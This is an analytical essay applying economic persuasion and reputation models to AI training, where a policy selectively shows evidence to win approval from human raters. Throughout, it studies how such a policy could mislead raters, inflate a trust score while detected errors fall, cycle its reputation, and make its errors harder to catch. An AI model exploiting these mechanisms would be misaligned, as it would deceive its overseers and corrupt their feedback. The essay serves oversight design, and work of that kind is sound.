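Learning theorists call this problem "apple tasting". Harris, Podimata and Wu (2023), in *Strategic Apple Tasting*, credit it to Helmbold and colleagues, who imagined someone sorting fresh apples from rotten ones and finding out which is which only by tasting. Because she learns nothing from the apples she rejects, a sorter who always follows her current best guess can go on rejecting a good kind of apple indefinitely.

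The simplest way out is to check a sample of rejected answers. A rater who has lost faith in the committed scheme at α = 2 and then checks a random 5% of answers needs about 200 answers to recover, compared with ten if she learned about all of them. She can do it faster by choosing what to check. Every answer with an unfavourable display proves unsupported and multiplies the factor by 2/3, so four or five such checks are always enough to bring her back. If the displays really were random, a third of these answers would be supported, and finding a single one would rule out the committed scheme. (Four checks in a row would miss this about one time in five.)

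Each check requires somebody to find out the truth, which is the work raters were trying to avoid by relying on the displays. Checking lets the rater recover any information that the displays contain. With a sender that misleads on a quarter of unsupported answers, her accuracy rises from 2/3 to 5/6. With the committed sender, her accuracy does not improve, and only the sender benefits from her return to the displays.

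She could also learn by approving answers that she would normally reject and seeing how they turn out. She then needs no separate check, but she will approve some bad answers. If she approves 300 answers regardless of their displays, about 200 of those verdicts will be wrong, compared with 100 if she had rejected them all.

Harris and colleagues study how to do this when the people being judged can also make themselves look better. In their model, a decision-maker such as a bank sets a cut-off, and each applicant can alter their application by a limited amount to get over it. The bank learns how good an applicant was only if it accepts them. Its regret is the gap between its total reward and what the best fixed rule would have earned if everyone had applied truthfully.

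One algorithm accepts every applicant for a fixed number of rounds, so nobody has a reason to manipulate their application and the bank collects honest data. The algorithm then sets a cut-off strict enough to allow for the expected manipulation. Over T applicants, the regret grows roughly in proportion to T to the power 2/3. Ignoring constants, that is about 10,000 for a million applicants, or an average of 1% of an applicant's worth per decision.

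Another algorithm learns while it selects, using only data that nobody has manipulated. Manipulation takes effort, so in this model an applicant who manipulates stops exactly at the cut-off, and anyone above it has not manipulated. Regret then grows roughly with the square root of T, which would be 1,000 for a million applicants. But the one-sided feedback introduces a constant that grows exponentially with the number of attributes in each application. If there are 20 attributes and applicants can shift theirs by half a unit on the model's scale, the constant is around a million. Accepting everyone at first can be better unless T is enormous.

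The approach carries over only partly to AI training. If a company approves everything for a while, a policy gains nothing during that time by misleading or by improving, so it may keep its existing behavior. Harris and colleagues also assume a new applicant in each round. A single policy that plays throughout could have a reason to look good during the trial period to get a more lenient cut-off later, if it has any stake in later rounds.

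### Raters who were never fully convinced

Ko's raters trust the announcement completely until they abandon it. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, model partial trust by having a person give weight τ to the announced scheme and 1 − τ to some other scheme, then apply Bayes's rule to the mixture. They report an experiment by Hu in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they weren't completely confident in the source of their information.

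This is a serious problem for the committed scheme, which leaves raters only just willing to approve, so any doubt makes them reject from the start. If a sender misleads on a quarter of unsupported answers, raters still approve with doubt up to τ = 1/2.

If a rater also revises τ as outcomes arrive, her initial trust works like Ko's threshold. Suppose she starts out 90% sure of the announced scheme and gives the other 10% to the random one, and the sender misleads on a quarter of unsupported answers. She stops approving when her trust falls below 1/2, which requires a Bayes factor above 9. Because the factor only doubles or halves, it must reach 16, which has a probability of 1/16. The sender's long-run approval rate is therefore about 0.47. With raters like her, a policy that leaves a margin for doubt keeps an advantage of about 0.14, whereas the committed scheme would gain nothing.

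Noor and Yang also show that complete trust can be tested. Making a signal rarer by the same proportion in every state doesn't change what it means to someone who fully trusts the source, but someone with doubts may find its rarity suspicious. In their example, an email from a work acquaintance asking for money is so unusual that a scam seems more likely.

The same effect limits the strategy of mixing in some conclusive evidence. Suppose a rater gives the announcement 90% weight and otherwise thinks that seemingly conclusive evidence appears on 5% of answers regardless of quality. She will be 98% sure that an answer with such evidence is supported if the policy attaches it to half of its supported answers, but only 58% sure if the policy attaches it to 1% of them.

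### A mistaken theory that helps the sender

In Ko's model the raters' mistake hurts the sender, since a rater who thinks the displays are random never approves anything. In *Strategically Controlling Worldviews* (Ba, Dmitriev, Hang and colleagues, 2025), the receiver's mistake helps the sender. As Ko describes the model, the receiver doesn't know whether the sender is biased and compares two theories using the same Bayes factor rule. The correct theory is that a biased sender is disclosing evidence selectively, and the mistaken one is that an unbiased sender is disclosing everything. The biased sender tries to lead the receiver to adopt the mistaken theory in the long run, because it is more favourable to the sender.

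A small example shows one way in which outcome feedback could fail to prevent this. Take raters who approve only if an answer has at least a 4/5 chance of being supported. They consider two theories:

- The policy is selective, and half of the answers with a favourable display are unsupported.
- The policy is candid but makes honest mistakes on one such answer in five.

In fact the policy misleads on a fifth of unsupported answers, so two in seven of the answers with a favourable display are unsupported. The raters are right to suspect selection, but they overestimate it. Each unsupported answer they approve multiplies the odds of the candid theory by 0.4, and each supported one multiplies them by 1.6. Seven typical approvals, two unsupported and five supported, multiply the odds by about 1.7. Unless an early run of failures makes the raters stop approving answers, they become increasingly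 convinced that the policy is candid.

The policy's approval rate is then 0.47, although raters who knew its scheme would reject everything. Even the best committed scheme would be approved at a rate of only 5/12, or 0.42, by raters this demanding. The raters' learning leaves the sender better off than commitment would, because neither theory they considered was accurate. If they had also considered mild selection, they would have settled on it from the same record.

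A careful rater can still hold the favourable theory. *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (2026) describes a receiver who reads the displayed evidence carefully and averages it, but doesn't consider how the advocates chose what to display. Someone who believed a simple but wrong model of where the evidence came from would do the same by following Bayes's rule. Such a rater would weigh two favourable studies correctly but make no allowance for the five that the policy left out. If the policy showed the same study three times, she might treat it as three independent confirmations.

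Selective disclosure can hurt the sender if receivers understand that it is possible. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender that publicly commits to one experiment and can then run more in private and show only some of the results. The receiver doesn't know how many more the sender can run. If she is uncertain enough about this, and the sender would be tempted to select results after its best committed experiment, no equilibrium gives the sender its commitment payoff. A policy that can quietly rerun a test until it passes could therefore earn less from raters who suspect this than if it could not rerun the test.

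## A trust score that counts only detected errors

Ko's raters remember every outcome and weigh the whole record against two explicit theories. People who buy from strangers online usually have much less information, often only a score that rises when the seller behaves well and falls when somebody catches the seller cheating. A company could use a similar score to track how far raters should trust a policy. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Arcaklioglu and Eksin, 2026) works out what happens to such a score when some of the cheating goes undetected.

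In the paper's example, a seller of refurbished phones knows the condition of each phone and can describe a bad one as excellent. Some buyers find the water damage and complain, while others never notice or report it. The sender is like the seller, and raters are like the buyers. The sender presents every supported answer favourably and misleadingly does the same for a share u of the unsupported ones. Each rater judges one answer and sees how the sender presents it, along with a public score r between 0 and 1. She takes r to be the share of unsupported answers that the sender presents as unsupported.

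### How the score moves and where it rests

After each episode, the new score is

r' = (1 − ρ)r + ρλ,

where ρ sets how fast the score moves and λ depends on what happened.

| Event | λ | Effect on the score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Supported answer, shown favourably | r | none |
| Unsupported answer, shown honestly as unsupported | 1 | rises by ρ(1 − r) |
| Unsupported answer, shown favourably, and somebody detects it | 0 | falls by ρr |
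| Unsupported answer, shown favourably, and nobody detects it | r | none |

With ρ = 0.05 and a score of 0.8, an honest admission raises the score to 0.81 and a detected deception lowers it to 0.76. An undetected deception leaves the score unchanged, as does a good answer.

The chance that somebody detects a misleading display is γ. In the main version of the model, γ doesn't depend on whether the rater approved the answer, because Arcaklioglu and Eksin intend detection to include audits, outside inspections and mystery shoppers as well as complaints.

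The score stops drifting when its expected rises and falls balance. For each unsupported answer, there is a chance 1 − u of a rise proportional to 1 − r, and a chance γu of a fall proportional to r. So at rest

(1 − u)(1 − r) = γur, which gives r*(u) = (1 − u) ÷ (1 − u + γu).

If u = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, the score settles at 0.5 ÷ 0.65, or about 0.77, although the sender is honest only half the time. Out of 100 unsupported answers, the sender admits that 50 are unsupported and misleads on the other 50, and checkers catch 15 of those. The record therefore holds 65 entries, 50 of them honest. The score accurately summarizes this record, but the record omits the 35 deceptions that checkers missed.

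The base rate affects how quickly the score moves, since only unsupported answers can move it, but not where the score settles.

Arcaklioglu and Eksin call the gap between the resting score and the sender's true honesty the credibility premium. It is zero if the sender never misleads or always does, and it is largest when the misleading rate u is 1 ÷ (1 + √γ), which is 0.65 for γ = 0.3.

| Misleading rate u | True honesty | Resting score (γ = 0.3) | Credibility premium |
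| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.29 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.17 |

The gap can get much bigger than this. If checkers catch only one deception in twenty, a sender that is honest 18% of the time can hold a score of 0.82. When deception is rare, the premium is small, but the relative error is largest. A sender that misleads on 5% of unsupported answers, with a detection rate of γ = 0.3, has a score of 0.984, so raters think it misleads on only 1.6% of them.

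### Raters who believe the score and raters who correct it

Arcaklioglu and Eksin give each rater her own threshold for approving an answer. By default, the thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, so if the display and the score together imply a 65% chance that an answer is supported, 65% of raters approve it. In the running example, every rater has a threshold of 1/2, so either all of them approve an answer or none do. The running example also uses a base rate of 1/3, while Arcaklioglu and Eksin use 0.3. Their approval rates therefore can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

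The sender with u = 0.5 shows 0.3 + (0.7 × 0.5) = 65% of answers favourably. Raters who take the score of 0.77 at face value think the misleading rate is 0.23, so they put the chance that a favourably shown answer is supported at 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.23) = 0.65. The sender's approval rate is therefore 0.65 × 0.65 = 0.4225, the most it can get from these raters in the long run.

Raters who know γ can undo the bias by solving the resting formula for u:

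û = (1 − r) ÷ (1 − (1 − γ)r).

A score of 0.77 then gives the correct û = 0.5. These raters put the chance of support at 0.46, and the sender's approval rate falls to 0.65 × 0.46 = 0.300, the honest value in this model. The approval rate would be the same at any other misleading rate, because each extra favourable display makes all of them just enough less convincing to cancel the gain. The sender would gain nothing from commitment either, so its whole advantage of 0.1225 comes from the errors missing from the record.

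Correcting the score doesn't always remove the sender's advantage. If the median rater approves when the chance of support is at least 1/4, the base rate of 0.3 is enough for most raters to approve. A sender that misleads on everything then gets 56% approval, even from raters who know it is doing so. Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that the best policy against raters who correct the score is always complete honesty or complete deception, so correction removes only the gain from managing the score. When raters are very strict, even an inflated score doesn't help the sender. If the median threshold is at least 1 ÷ (1 + γ), about 77% here, honesty is the best policy against raters who believe the score.

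The same formulas apply to the running example, where raters approve if they think the misleading rate is at most 1/2. Raters who correct the score limit the sender to its commitment value of 2/3. Raters who believe the score approve whenever it is at least 1/2. With γ = 0.3, the sender can keep the score at 1/2 while misleading on 77% of unsupported answers. This gives an approval rate of about 0.85 and an advantage of 0.51, compared with 0.33 under commitment. Those raters are right 49% of the time and would do better by rejecting everything. In practice, the sender would have to mislead slightly less often than this, because the score fluctuates and these raters all stop approving at once when it falls below 1/2.

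Arcaklioglu and Eksin assume a likelihood that raters take a score at face value, rather than deriving it from something more basic, and cite studies of inflated feedback on real platforms as motivation. One of these, *The Sound of Silence in Online Feedback* by Dellarocas and Wood, starts from the fact that traders are more inclined to report some kinds of outcome than others, and offers users a way to correct for the missing reports.

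A sender also looks better when raters detect fewer of its errors. The table below shows the sender's best long-run choice against raters who believe the score, at the default settings.

| Detection chance γ | Best misleading rate | Resting score | Approval rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
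| 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.32 |

From the bottom row of the table to the top, the sender misleads more and its score rises. If a company used these scores to compare a policy in a field where errors are easy to catch with one in a field where they are hard to catch, it could easily prefer the less honest policy.

### Why building up trust and spending it gains nothing

Arcaklioglu and Eksin prove that if the score moves slowly, the sender can do no better by cycling than by misleading at a steady rate that holds the score at one well-chosen level. In a cycle, the sender stays honest until the score is high, misleads freely until it is low, and then starts again.

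For each score, exactly one misleading rate keeps the score steady on average, and that rate is û from the formula above. The score's holding value is the approval rate the sender gets by staying at that score. At the default settings, the holding value peaks at 0.4225 when the score is 0.77. It is about 0.405 at a score of 0.6 and about 0.397 at a score of 0.9.

Suppose a sender departs from the steady rate when the score is 0.8 and ρ is 0.05. Misleading on one more unsupported answer gains it 0.68 of an approval on average, since 68% of raters approve a favourable display at that score. Misleading also lowers the score by 0.012 on average, whereas honesty would have raised it by 0.010, a difference of 0.022. The sender therefore gains 0.31 approvals for each 0.01 of score it gives up. If it is instead honest on one more answer, it gives up 0.68 of an approval and gains 0.022 of score, which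 is the same ratio. The two ratios are equal at every score because approvals and the expected change in the score are both linear in u.

Raising the score by a hundredth of a point means giving up about 0.18 approvals at a score of 0.6 and 0.44 at 0.9. The sender can't exploit this difference by cycling the score, because a slow-moving score passes through every level in between, and the sender regains at each level on the way down the approvals it gave up there on the way up. Over the cycle, it therefore earns an average of the values of holding the score at each level, which can't exceed the best of them. A cycle between 0.6 and 0.9 earns about 0.415.

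A sender can still benefit once from trust it didn't have to earn. With ρ = 0.05, a sender that starts with a score of 0.95 can gain about seven extra approvals as its score falls to 0.77, while one that starts at 0.05 loses about ten as its score rises to 0.77. A new model that inherits its predecessor's good reputation would be like the first sender. Seven extra approvals make no difference to the average over a long run.

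The proof is exact only as ρ approaches zero. For scores that update faster, Arcaklioglu and Eksin show that the possible gain over the best holding value is at most proportional to ρ. They also computed the best policy numerically at ρ = 0.05, and it beat a simple cut-off rule by no more than 0.0005.

Under that cut-off rule, the sender misleads when its score is above about 0.77 and is honest when it is below. A sender that can't see its score can win as much approval in the long run by misleading on a random half of unsupported answers. Both strategies require the sender to be honest on some answers where misleading would have won approval. Training that rewards each answer separately gives a policy no reason to do this, since at any given score a misleading display wins some approvals and an honest admission wins none. We should expect such training to push u towards 1 and the score towards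 0. At the default settings, that sender ends up with an approval rate of 0.30, no better than honesty, and in the running example it ends up with no approvals.

### Where cycles do pay

The argument assumes that the sender can change its behavior without penalty. Arcaklioglu and Eksin simulated a sender that must be either fully honest or fully deceptive at any moment and incurs a fixed penalty, measured in approvals, each time it switches. With a penalty of 0.005 or less, the best range for the score to swing through still had zero width. At 0.01 the best range was 0.05 wide, and at 0.02 or more it was 0.10 wide, the widest they tried. A sender that can randomize avoids the penalty by misleading at a constant rate.

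Cycles also help when some episodes matter more than others. In another simulation, the number of buyers rose and fell with the seasons by up to half its average. Building trust before the peak and using it up during the peak raised weighted sales by 5.4% when a season lasted 200 episodes, by 1.3% when it lasted 400, and by a negligible amount when it lasted 1,000. In the cases with a clear gain, the trust score peaked a quarter of a season before demand did. A training run would create a similar incentive if the last evaluation before release counted for much more than the others and the policy could tell when it was coming.

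In both exceptions, raters still respond to the score in a simple way. Models in which fully rational buyers see only part of a seller's record can produce trust cycles for a different reason, related to what the buyers infer.

### When only approved answers get checked

Complaints and returns, unlike audits, come only from people who accepted the answer. If a misleading display can be detected only after a rater approves it, the chance of catching it falls from γ to γ times the share of raters who approve it. With u = 0.5 and γ = 0.3, the score then settles at about 0.82 instead of 0.77.

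Arcaklioglu and Eksin find that the sender earns 7% to 14% more under this rule, and that cycles still gain nothing when the score moves slowly. The rule affects cautious raters most. They approve few answers and therefore catch few errors, so the sender doesn't need to keep its score as high. When the raters' penalty for approving an unsupported answer is twice the default, the sender's best score drops from 0.90 to 0.84.

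Raters in this model can't get stuck in permanent distrust as Ko's can, even though both may learn only from approvals. Honestly admitting an error raises the score whether or not anyone approved the answer, so a sender that has lost all trust can earn it back. This depends on the record crediting only genuine admissions. A policy could inflate its score more easily if it also earned credit for falsely calling its good answers wrong, but the model excludes this by assumption.

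### What a rating programme would need to estimate γ

The correction works only if raters know γ, which they can't calculate from the record because it doesn't include undetected deceptions. One way to measure γ is to plant misleading answers and count how many the checkers catch. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose this for people who review AI agents' work inside AI companies. American airport security already projects fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray images, and clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results the regulator knows. As of November 2026, Pistillo and colleagues knew of no published test of this kind on human reviewers at AI companies.

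A study of teaching videos suggests what such a test might find. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) replaced some of an AI judge's video scores with wrong ones, then had 12 experienced teachers check the scores. The teachers caught 44% of the 26 planted errors, including 29% of those off by two points on a five-point scale and 55% of those off by four. So there may be no single γ to estimate, but a different one for each size and type of error.

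The teachers also wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores, which the trust score formula doesn't account for. If checkers wrongly flagged one supported answer in ten, the trust score of a completely honest sender in the running example would settle at 0.95 instead of 1. The base rate would also start to matter, because more supported answers would mean more false alarms.

The planted answers have to be added before any answers are selected for examination. If a company examines one answer in ten and its examiners catch 44% of the misleading ones they see, γ is about 0.04, and a sender that misleads half the time has a score of 0.96. Planting errors only among the answers already selected would give an estimate of 0.44 for γ. The estimate doesn't require many planted answers. With γ near 0.3, a hundred give a standard error of about 0.05.

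Making the planted errors resemble real ones is harder. Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate real detection, because reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test. Dong and colleagues left out any planted error that the teachers couldn't have verified from the video, which was sensible for their purpose but raises the catch rate. The catch rate also depends on the type of error. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI review systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all omissions, made by deleting information instead of inserting a mistake. A policy that wins approval by leaving out unfavourable studies makes the same kind of error, so a γ measured on inserted mistakes could be far too high for it.

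A programme can estimate how many errors its checkers miss, without planting any, by having two people check the same batch independently. If each finds 30 misleading answers and 10 of these are the same, the second checker found 10 of the first checker's 30, which suggests that each catches about a third of the total. The batch would then contain about 90 misleading answers, of which both checkers missed about 40. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, trace the method to a fish count in 1896 and show that some widely used versions often give estimates that are too small. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) offers other estimates for cases where nobody recorded which errors both checkers found, but these are likely to be less precise.

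Two checkers can't reveal errors that neither can detect. If the same batch contained another 90 misleading answers too subtle for either checker, the counts would be the same, but each checker's true γ would be a sixth instead of a third.

### If γ falls while the policy trains

Arcaklioglu and Eksin treat γ as fixed. The inference below applies their formula to a case they don't study, in which raters measure γ correctly once and the policy then becomes harder to catch.

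This can happen without the checkers getting any worse. Suppose half of a policy's misleading answers are crude and half are subtle, and checkers catch 50% of the crude ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Overall γ is 0.3. If training penalizes the answers that checkers catch, subtle answers may replace the crude ones, and γ would then fall to 0.1. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI-written research, that training on human feedback favours work that looks correct to human judges, so reviewers are less likely to catch the errors that remain.

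With γ = 0.1 and u still at 0.5, the score climbs from 0.77 to 0.91. Raters who go on correcting with the old value of 0.3 conclude that the misleading rate has halved to 0.25. In general, if they assume a detection chance γ̂ when the true one is γ, their estimate û satisfies

û ÷ (1 − û) = (γ ÷ γ̂) × u ÷ (1 − u).

Only the ratio of the true chance of catching a deception, γ, to the chance raters assume matters. Raters who estimate γ at three times its true value are in the same position as raters who catch a third of all deceptions and make no correction.

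In the running example, raters who assume γ = 0.3 approve whenever the score is at least 0.77. The next table shows how much a sender could influence them as the true γ falls.

| True γ | Misleading rate that holds the score at 0.77 | Approval rate | Rater accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
| 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.43 |

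Raters see the same score in every row and believe the misleading rate is 1/2. A correction that previously limited the sender to its commitment value now lets it exceed that value, and the raters would be better off rejecting everything.

There is some evidence on how far detection can fall, but it is disputed. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models against automated stand-ins for human approval and had people judge the answers under time limits. On questions about long stories, the share of wrong answers that people rejected fell from 59% to 35% with one reward model and from 53% to 30% with another. On programming problems, it fell from 70% to 52%. If a rating programme measured γ at 0.59 before training and γ then fell to 0.35, raters would estimate a misleading rate of 0.5 as 0.37.

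In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later examined the code and reported serious flaws. In the story task, the reward model never received the story, and the policy usually received too little of it to work out the answer, so training could reward little except sounding right. When they fixed this in one of the three settings and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They didn't repeat the tests with people. The original figures are therefore better evidence of what happens when the reward can't reflect whether an answer is correct than of how much γ falls in ordinary training.

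Wen and colleagues also tried an automated detector that had been almost perfect at spotting programs written by a model deliberately trained to sabotage its code. It did little better than chance on the wrong programs that their own training produced. A catch rate measured on planted errors may therefore not carry over to errors that training produces. Anyone who relies on planted errors should at least renew them as the policy changes, perhaps by having the current policy argue for answers already known to be wrong.

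Counting the favourable displays in their own records helps raters notice the fall in γ only if they know that the base rate hasn't changed. If two thirds of answers keep getting a favourable display while the score rises from 0.77 to 0.91, γ may have fallen to 0.1 with nothing else changing. But the figures would be the same if γ had stayed at 0.3, the base rate had risen to 5/9 and the misleading rate had fallen to 1/4. Checking a random sample of the current policy's favourably shown answers would distinguish the two cases. About 83% of them would be supported if the policy had improved, and 50% if its errors had only become harder to detect.

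## A full record of past accuracy, and a summarised one

Ko's raters compare too few theories, and raters who trust a score don't see the deceptions it leaves out. Best and Quigley's raters have neither limitation. Each can read every earlier display and review before she judges her one answer, and she knows the sender's strategy, as players in equilibrium models do. Because she already knows how the sender behaves, she needs the record only to tell whether to believe or ignore it this time. The sender remains from one rater to the next and cares about later approvals.

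In the running example, a full record limits this sender to the honest value of 1/3, or to less if reviews are sometimes wrong. A less informative record can raise the sender's value back to nearly 2/3.

### What disbelief has to cost

Suppose first that reviews are always right, and that raters ignore the sender forever after catching it misleading them once. A misleading display wins the sender one approval now but loses it 1/3 of an approval in every later episode. If the sender values each episode at δ times the one before, the lost approvals are worth δ ÷ (3(1 − δ)), which exceeds the one approval gained when δ is above 3/4. A sender that patient stays honest, so raters never have to ignore it. A sender that cares only about the current answer has δ = 0, and raters have no reason to believe it, whatever the record contains.

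*Honestly Dishonest* (Best and Quigley, 2016), an early version of the paper, gives a short argument that a patient sender can't do better by misleading on half of its unsupported answers, as it would under commitment. As in a single encounter, a sender that misleads only half the time must be indifferent between misleading and admitting the truth. The disbelief that follows a misleading display must therefore lose the sender exactly the one approval that the display wins. If the sender happens, by chance, to admit the truth every time, it wins approval only for supported answers, at most 1/3 on average. Because it was indifferent at every step, it does as well this way as it expected to at the start, so it can't have expected more than 1/3.

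Raters alternate between trusting the misleading sender and ignoring it. The sender averages 1/3 of an approval per episode, so raters must ignore it for three episodes to cancel one approval gained by misleading them. While they trust it, it misleads them in one episode out of three. They therefore ignore it as often as they trust it, and its approval rate of 2/3 while trusted averages out to 1/3 overall. This matches an honest sender's approval rate, but raters are right only 2/3 of the time instead of always.

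Mistaken reviews make things worse for everybody. Let p be the chance that a review is right. A misleading display now gets a bad review with probability p, so disbelief must cost 1/p approvals to deter it. But a supported answer also gets a bad review with probability 1 − p, and raters have to respond in the same way, because they can't tell the two cases apart. The sender's average payoff is

(1/3) × (1 − (1 − p)/p) = (2p − 1) ÷ (3p).

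The table shows what this means for a completely honest and very patient sender. (Where the number of episodes isn't whole, raters can choose randomly between the lengths on either side.)

| Chance that a review is right, p | Episodes of disbelief after a bad review | Share of all episodes spent in disbelief | Approval rate | Rater accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0.33 | 1 |
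| 0.9 | 3.75 | 11% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 33% | 0.22 | 0.89 |
| 0.6 | 15 | 67% | 0.11 | 0.78 |

Raters in the lower rows know that the sender has been honest and that the bad review was a mistake. They ignore the sender anyway, because a sender that expected forgiveness would start misleading them. During disbelief the two sides return to babbling, so ignoring the sender is also sensible for each rater.

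Best and Quigley explain that raters who can see the record can't remove the noise by judging the sender on a hundred reviews at a time. At some point in the hundred, the sender will have so few bad reviews that one more can't matter, or so many that it has already failed. It will then mislead on every unsupported answer. A rater who can see the count will know this and reject. She believes a display only if the sender would lose at least as much as it gained by misleading on that particular answer.

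Raters in this model can punish the sender only by disbelieving it, which also wastes its good answers. A developer training a policy can also subtract a penalty from the policy's reward whenever a bad review comes in. At p = 0.9, any penalty between 1.11 and 10 approvals removes the incentive to mislead while preserving the incentive to present supported answers favourably. At p = 0.75, the range is 1.33 to 4. Such a penalty works even on a policy with δ = 0, and raters can go on believing the displays. However, the training process must wait for the review and attribute it to the right answer.

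### When a full record is enough

With a full record, a patient sender can sometimes match its commitment value. Best and Quigley prove that, outside knife-edge cases, it can do so if and only if reviews are always right and its best committed scheme doesn't randomize, meaning that each kind of answer always gets the same display. The running example doesn't meet the second condition.

However, the condition doesn't require honesty. Suppose answers vary in quality from 0 to 100, with every value equally common, and raters approve when they expect a quality of at least 60. An honest sender would win approval for the best 40% of answers. The best committed scheme gives a favourable display to every answer above 20, because the average quality of those answers is exactly 60. This scheme wins approval for 80% of answers and never chooses a display at random. If later reviews reveal the exact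 quality, raters can check that the sender never goes below 20 and punish it only if it does. The sender then gets its full commitment value, although raters would have rejected half of the answers they approve if they had known the exact quality. A full record of past accuracy therefore protects raters much better when answers are either right or wrong than when their quality varies by degrees.

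Differences among raters can work in the other direction. In the running example, the sender gets 1/3 whether it is honest or misleads half the time, so it has no reason to prefer honesty. Now suppose that one rater in five approves only if she is at least 95% sure, and the sender can't tell which raters these are. A committed sender would still mislead on half of the unsupported answers, losing the strict raters' approval and getting 2/3 × 0.8 = 0.53. With a full and accurate record, disbelief cancels the sender's gains on unsupported answers, leaving only its gains on supported ones. These are 1/3 if it is honest and 1/3 × 0.8 = 0.27 if it misleads half the time, so it now strictly prefers honesty. Best and Quigley prove a general version for yes-or-no questions in which approval rises smoothly with the raters' confidence. In that setting, the best scheme with commitment always differs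 from the best one without it, unless the committed scheme involves no randomizing.

In the original example, the sender can't reach 2/3 because raters can't distinguish a permitted deception from an extra one. Best and Quigley's "coin and cup" solves this problem. Before each answer, the sender flips a coin that the rater can't see, and it presents an unsupported answer favourably only if the coin shows heads. After the verdict, the result of the flip is added to the public record, and raters punish the sender only for misleading on tails. To the current rater, the sender seems to mislead at random half the time, but later raters can check that it followed a fixed rule.

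The coin gives a patient sender the full 2/3 when reviews are accurate, without any episodes of disbelief. When reviews can be mistaken, the sender's payoff is 2/3 − (1 − p)/(6p), which is 0.65 at p = 0.9 and 0.61 at p = 0.75. A finer random device than a coin can give one side or the other a slightly higher payoff. A computer could replace the coin with a random number that it encrypts before the verdict and reveals afterwards.

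A sender that faces many raters at once can mislead a fixed share of them instead of using a coin. In Best and Quigley's example, a manager privately tells workers whether a project is worth their effort. If it isn't, the manager tells a randomly chosen half that it is. Each worker who hears good news thinks it has a 50% chance of being true, and the total output later shows whether the manager misled exactly half. If several raters judge the same answer separately, and a policy can show each of them different evidence, the policy could divide the raters in the same way.

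### A record that shows only good or bad

Best and Quigley's "review aggregator" replaces the full history with one of two ratings, good or bad. The sender starts with a good rating and keeps it for a long phase, after which the aggregator tests whether the displays and reviews fit the permitted scheme. If they do, the sender starts another good phase. Otherwise it gets a bad rating for a fixed period, during which raters ignore the sender. Raters see only the current rating and don't know when the next test is. The sender knows this but can't see the individual reviews.

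In a phase of 10,000 answers, with reviews that are right 90% of the time and a permitted misleading rate of 0.45, the sender should produce about 3,300 favourable displays with good reviews and about 3,033 with bad ones. Suppose it passes if both counts are within 150 of these figures. A sender that keeps to the scheme passes more than 99% of the time, because the share of mistaken reviews varies little over 10,000 answers. A sender that misleads on every unsupported answer gets over 6,000 bad reviews and fails. It gains about 3,700 approvals during the phase, but if failing gives it a bad rating for the next 10,000 answers, it loses about 6,300 approvals over that period.

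Each additional misleading display adds 0.9 of a bad review on average, so the sender can add up to about 170 before it should expect to fail. Even then, 51% of favourably shown answers are supported, and raters are still willing to approve them. The sender's long-run approval rate is about 0.63. Longer phases and a permitted misleading rate closer to 1/2 can bring it arbitrarily close to 2/3. In the 2024 *Journal of Political Economy* version, Best and Quigley go further and conclude that coarse summaries can support the commitment outcome without any loss. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (2025), which studies senders that disclose verifiable test results, describes the finding more cautiously, as holding at least approximately and under some conditions.

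It is essential that the raters don't know the test date. Suppose the sender prefers early approvals, so it misleads on every unsupported answer among the first 4,500 answers and is honest for the remaining 5,500. It has then misled on 45% of unsupported answers over the whole phase and passes the test. In the first part, every answer has a favourable display but only a third are supported, so a rater who knew she was in that part would reject. Since she doesn't know, she relies on the average over the phase, in which about 53% of favourably shown answers are supported, and she approves.

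The aggregator also needs the reviews. Jain gets a sender to its commitment value with a quota of favourable displays alone. But Best and Quigley point out that under a quota, a sender with even a slight preference for early approvals would use up all its favourable displays on the first two thirds of the answers, supported or not. Only a third of the favourably shown answers would then be supported, so raters would reject them even without knowing their place in the phase. Jain's result avoids this problem because it requires only that the sender's strategy be approximately optimal, which allows for small gains from timing. A test based on reviews doesn't depend on that allowance, because a sender that ignored the truth would get too many bad reviews.

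This arrangement still depends on a binding commitment, but the aggregator makes it instead of the sender. The aggregator has to apply its test as announced and keep the history hidden until the phase is over. It doesn't need to know which answers are supported, and it can publish the full history after each phase so that raters can confirm it followed the rule.

### Who gains from the summary

The sender always gains from a summary that permits the committed scheme. The effect on raters depends on how strict the test is and how accurate the reviews are. The table compares very patient senders when reviews are right 90% of the time.

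| What raters see | Sender's scheme | Approval rate | Sender's advantage | Rater accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full record | Honest | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.96 |
| Full record | Misleads on half | 0.30 | −0.04 | 0.67 |
| Good or bad rating, strict test | Almost always honest | about 0.33 | about 0 | nearly 1 |
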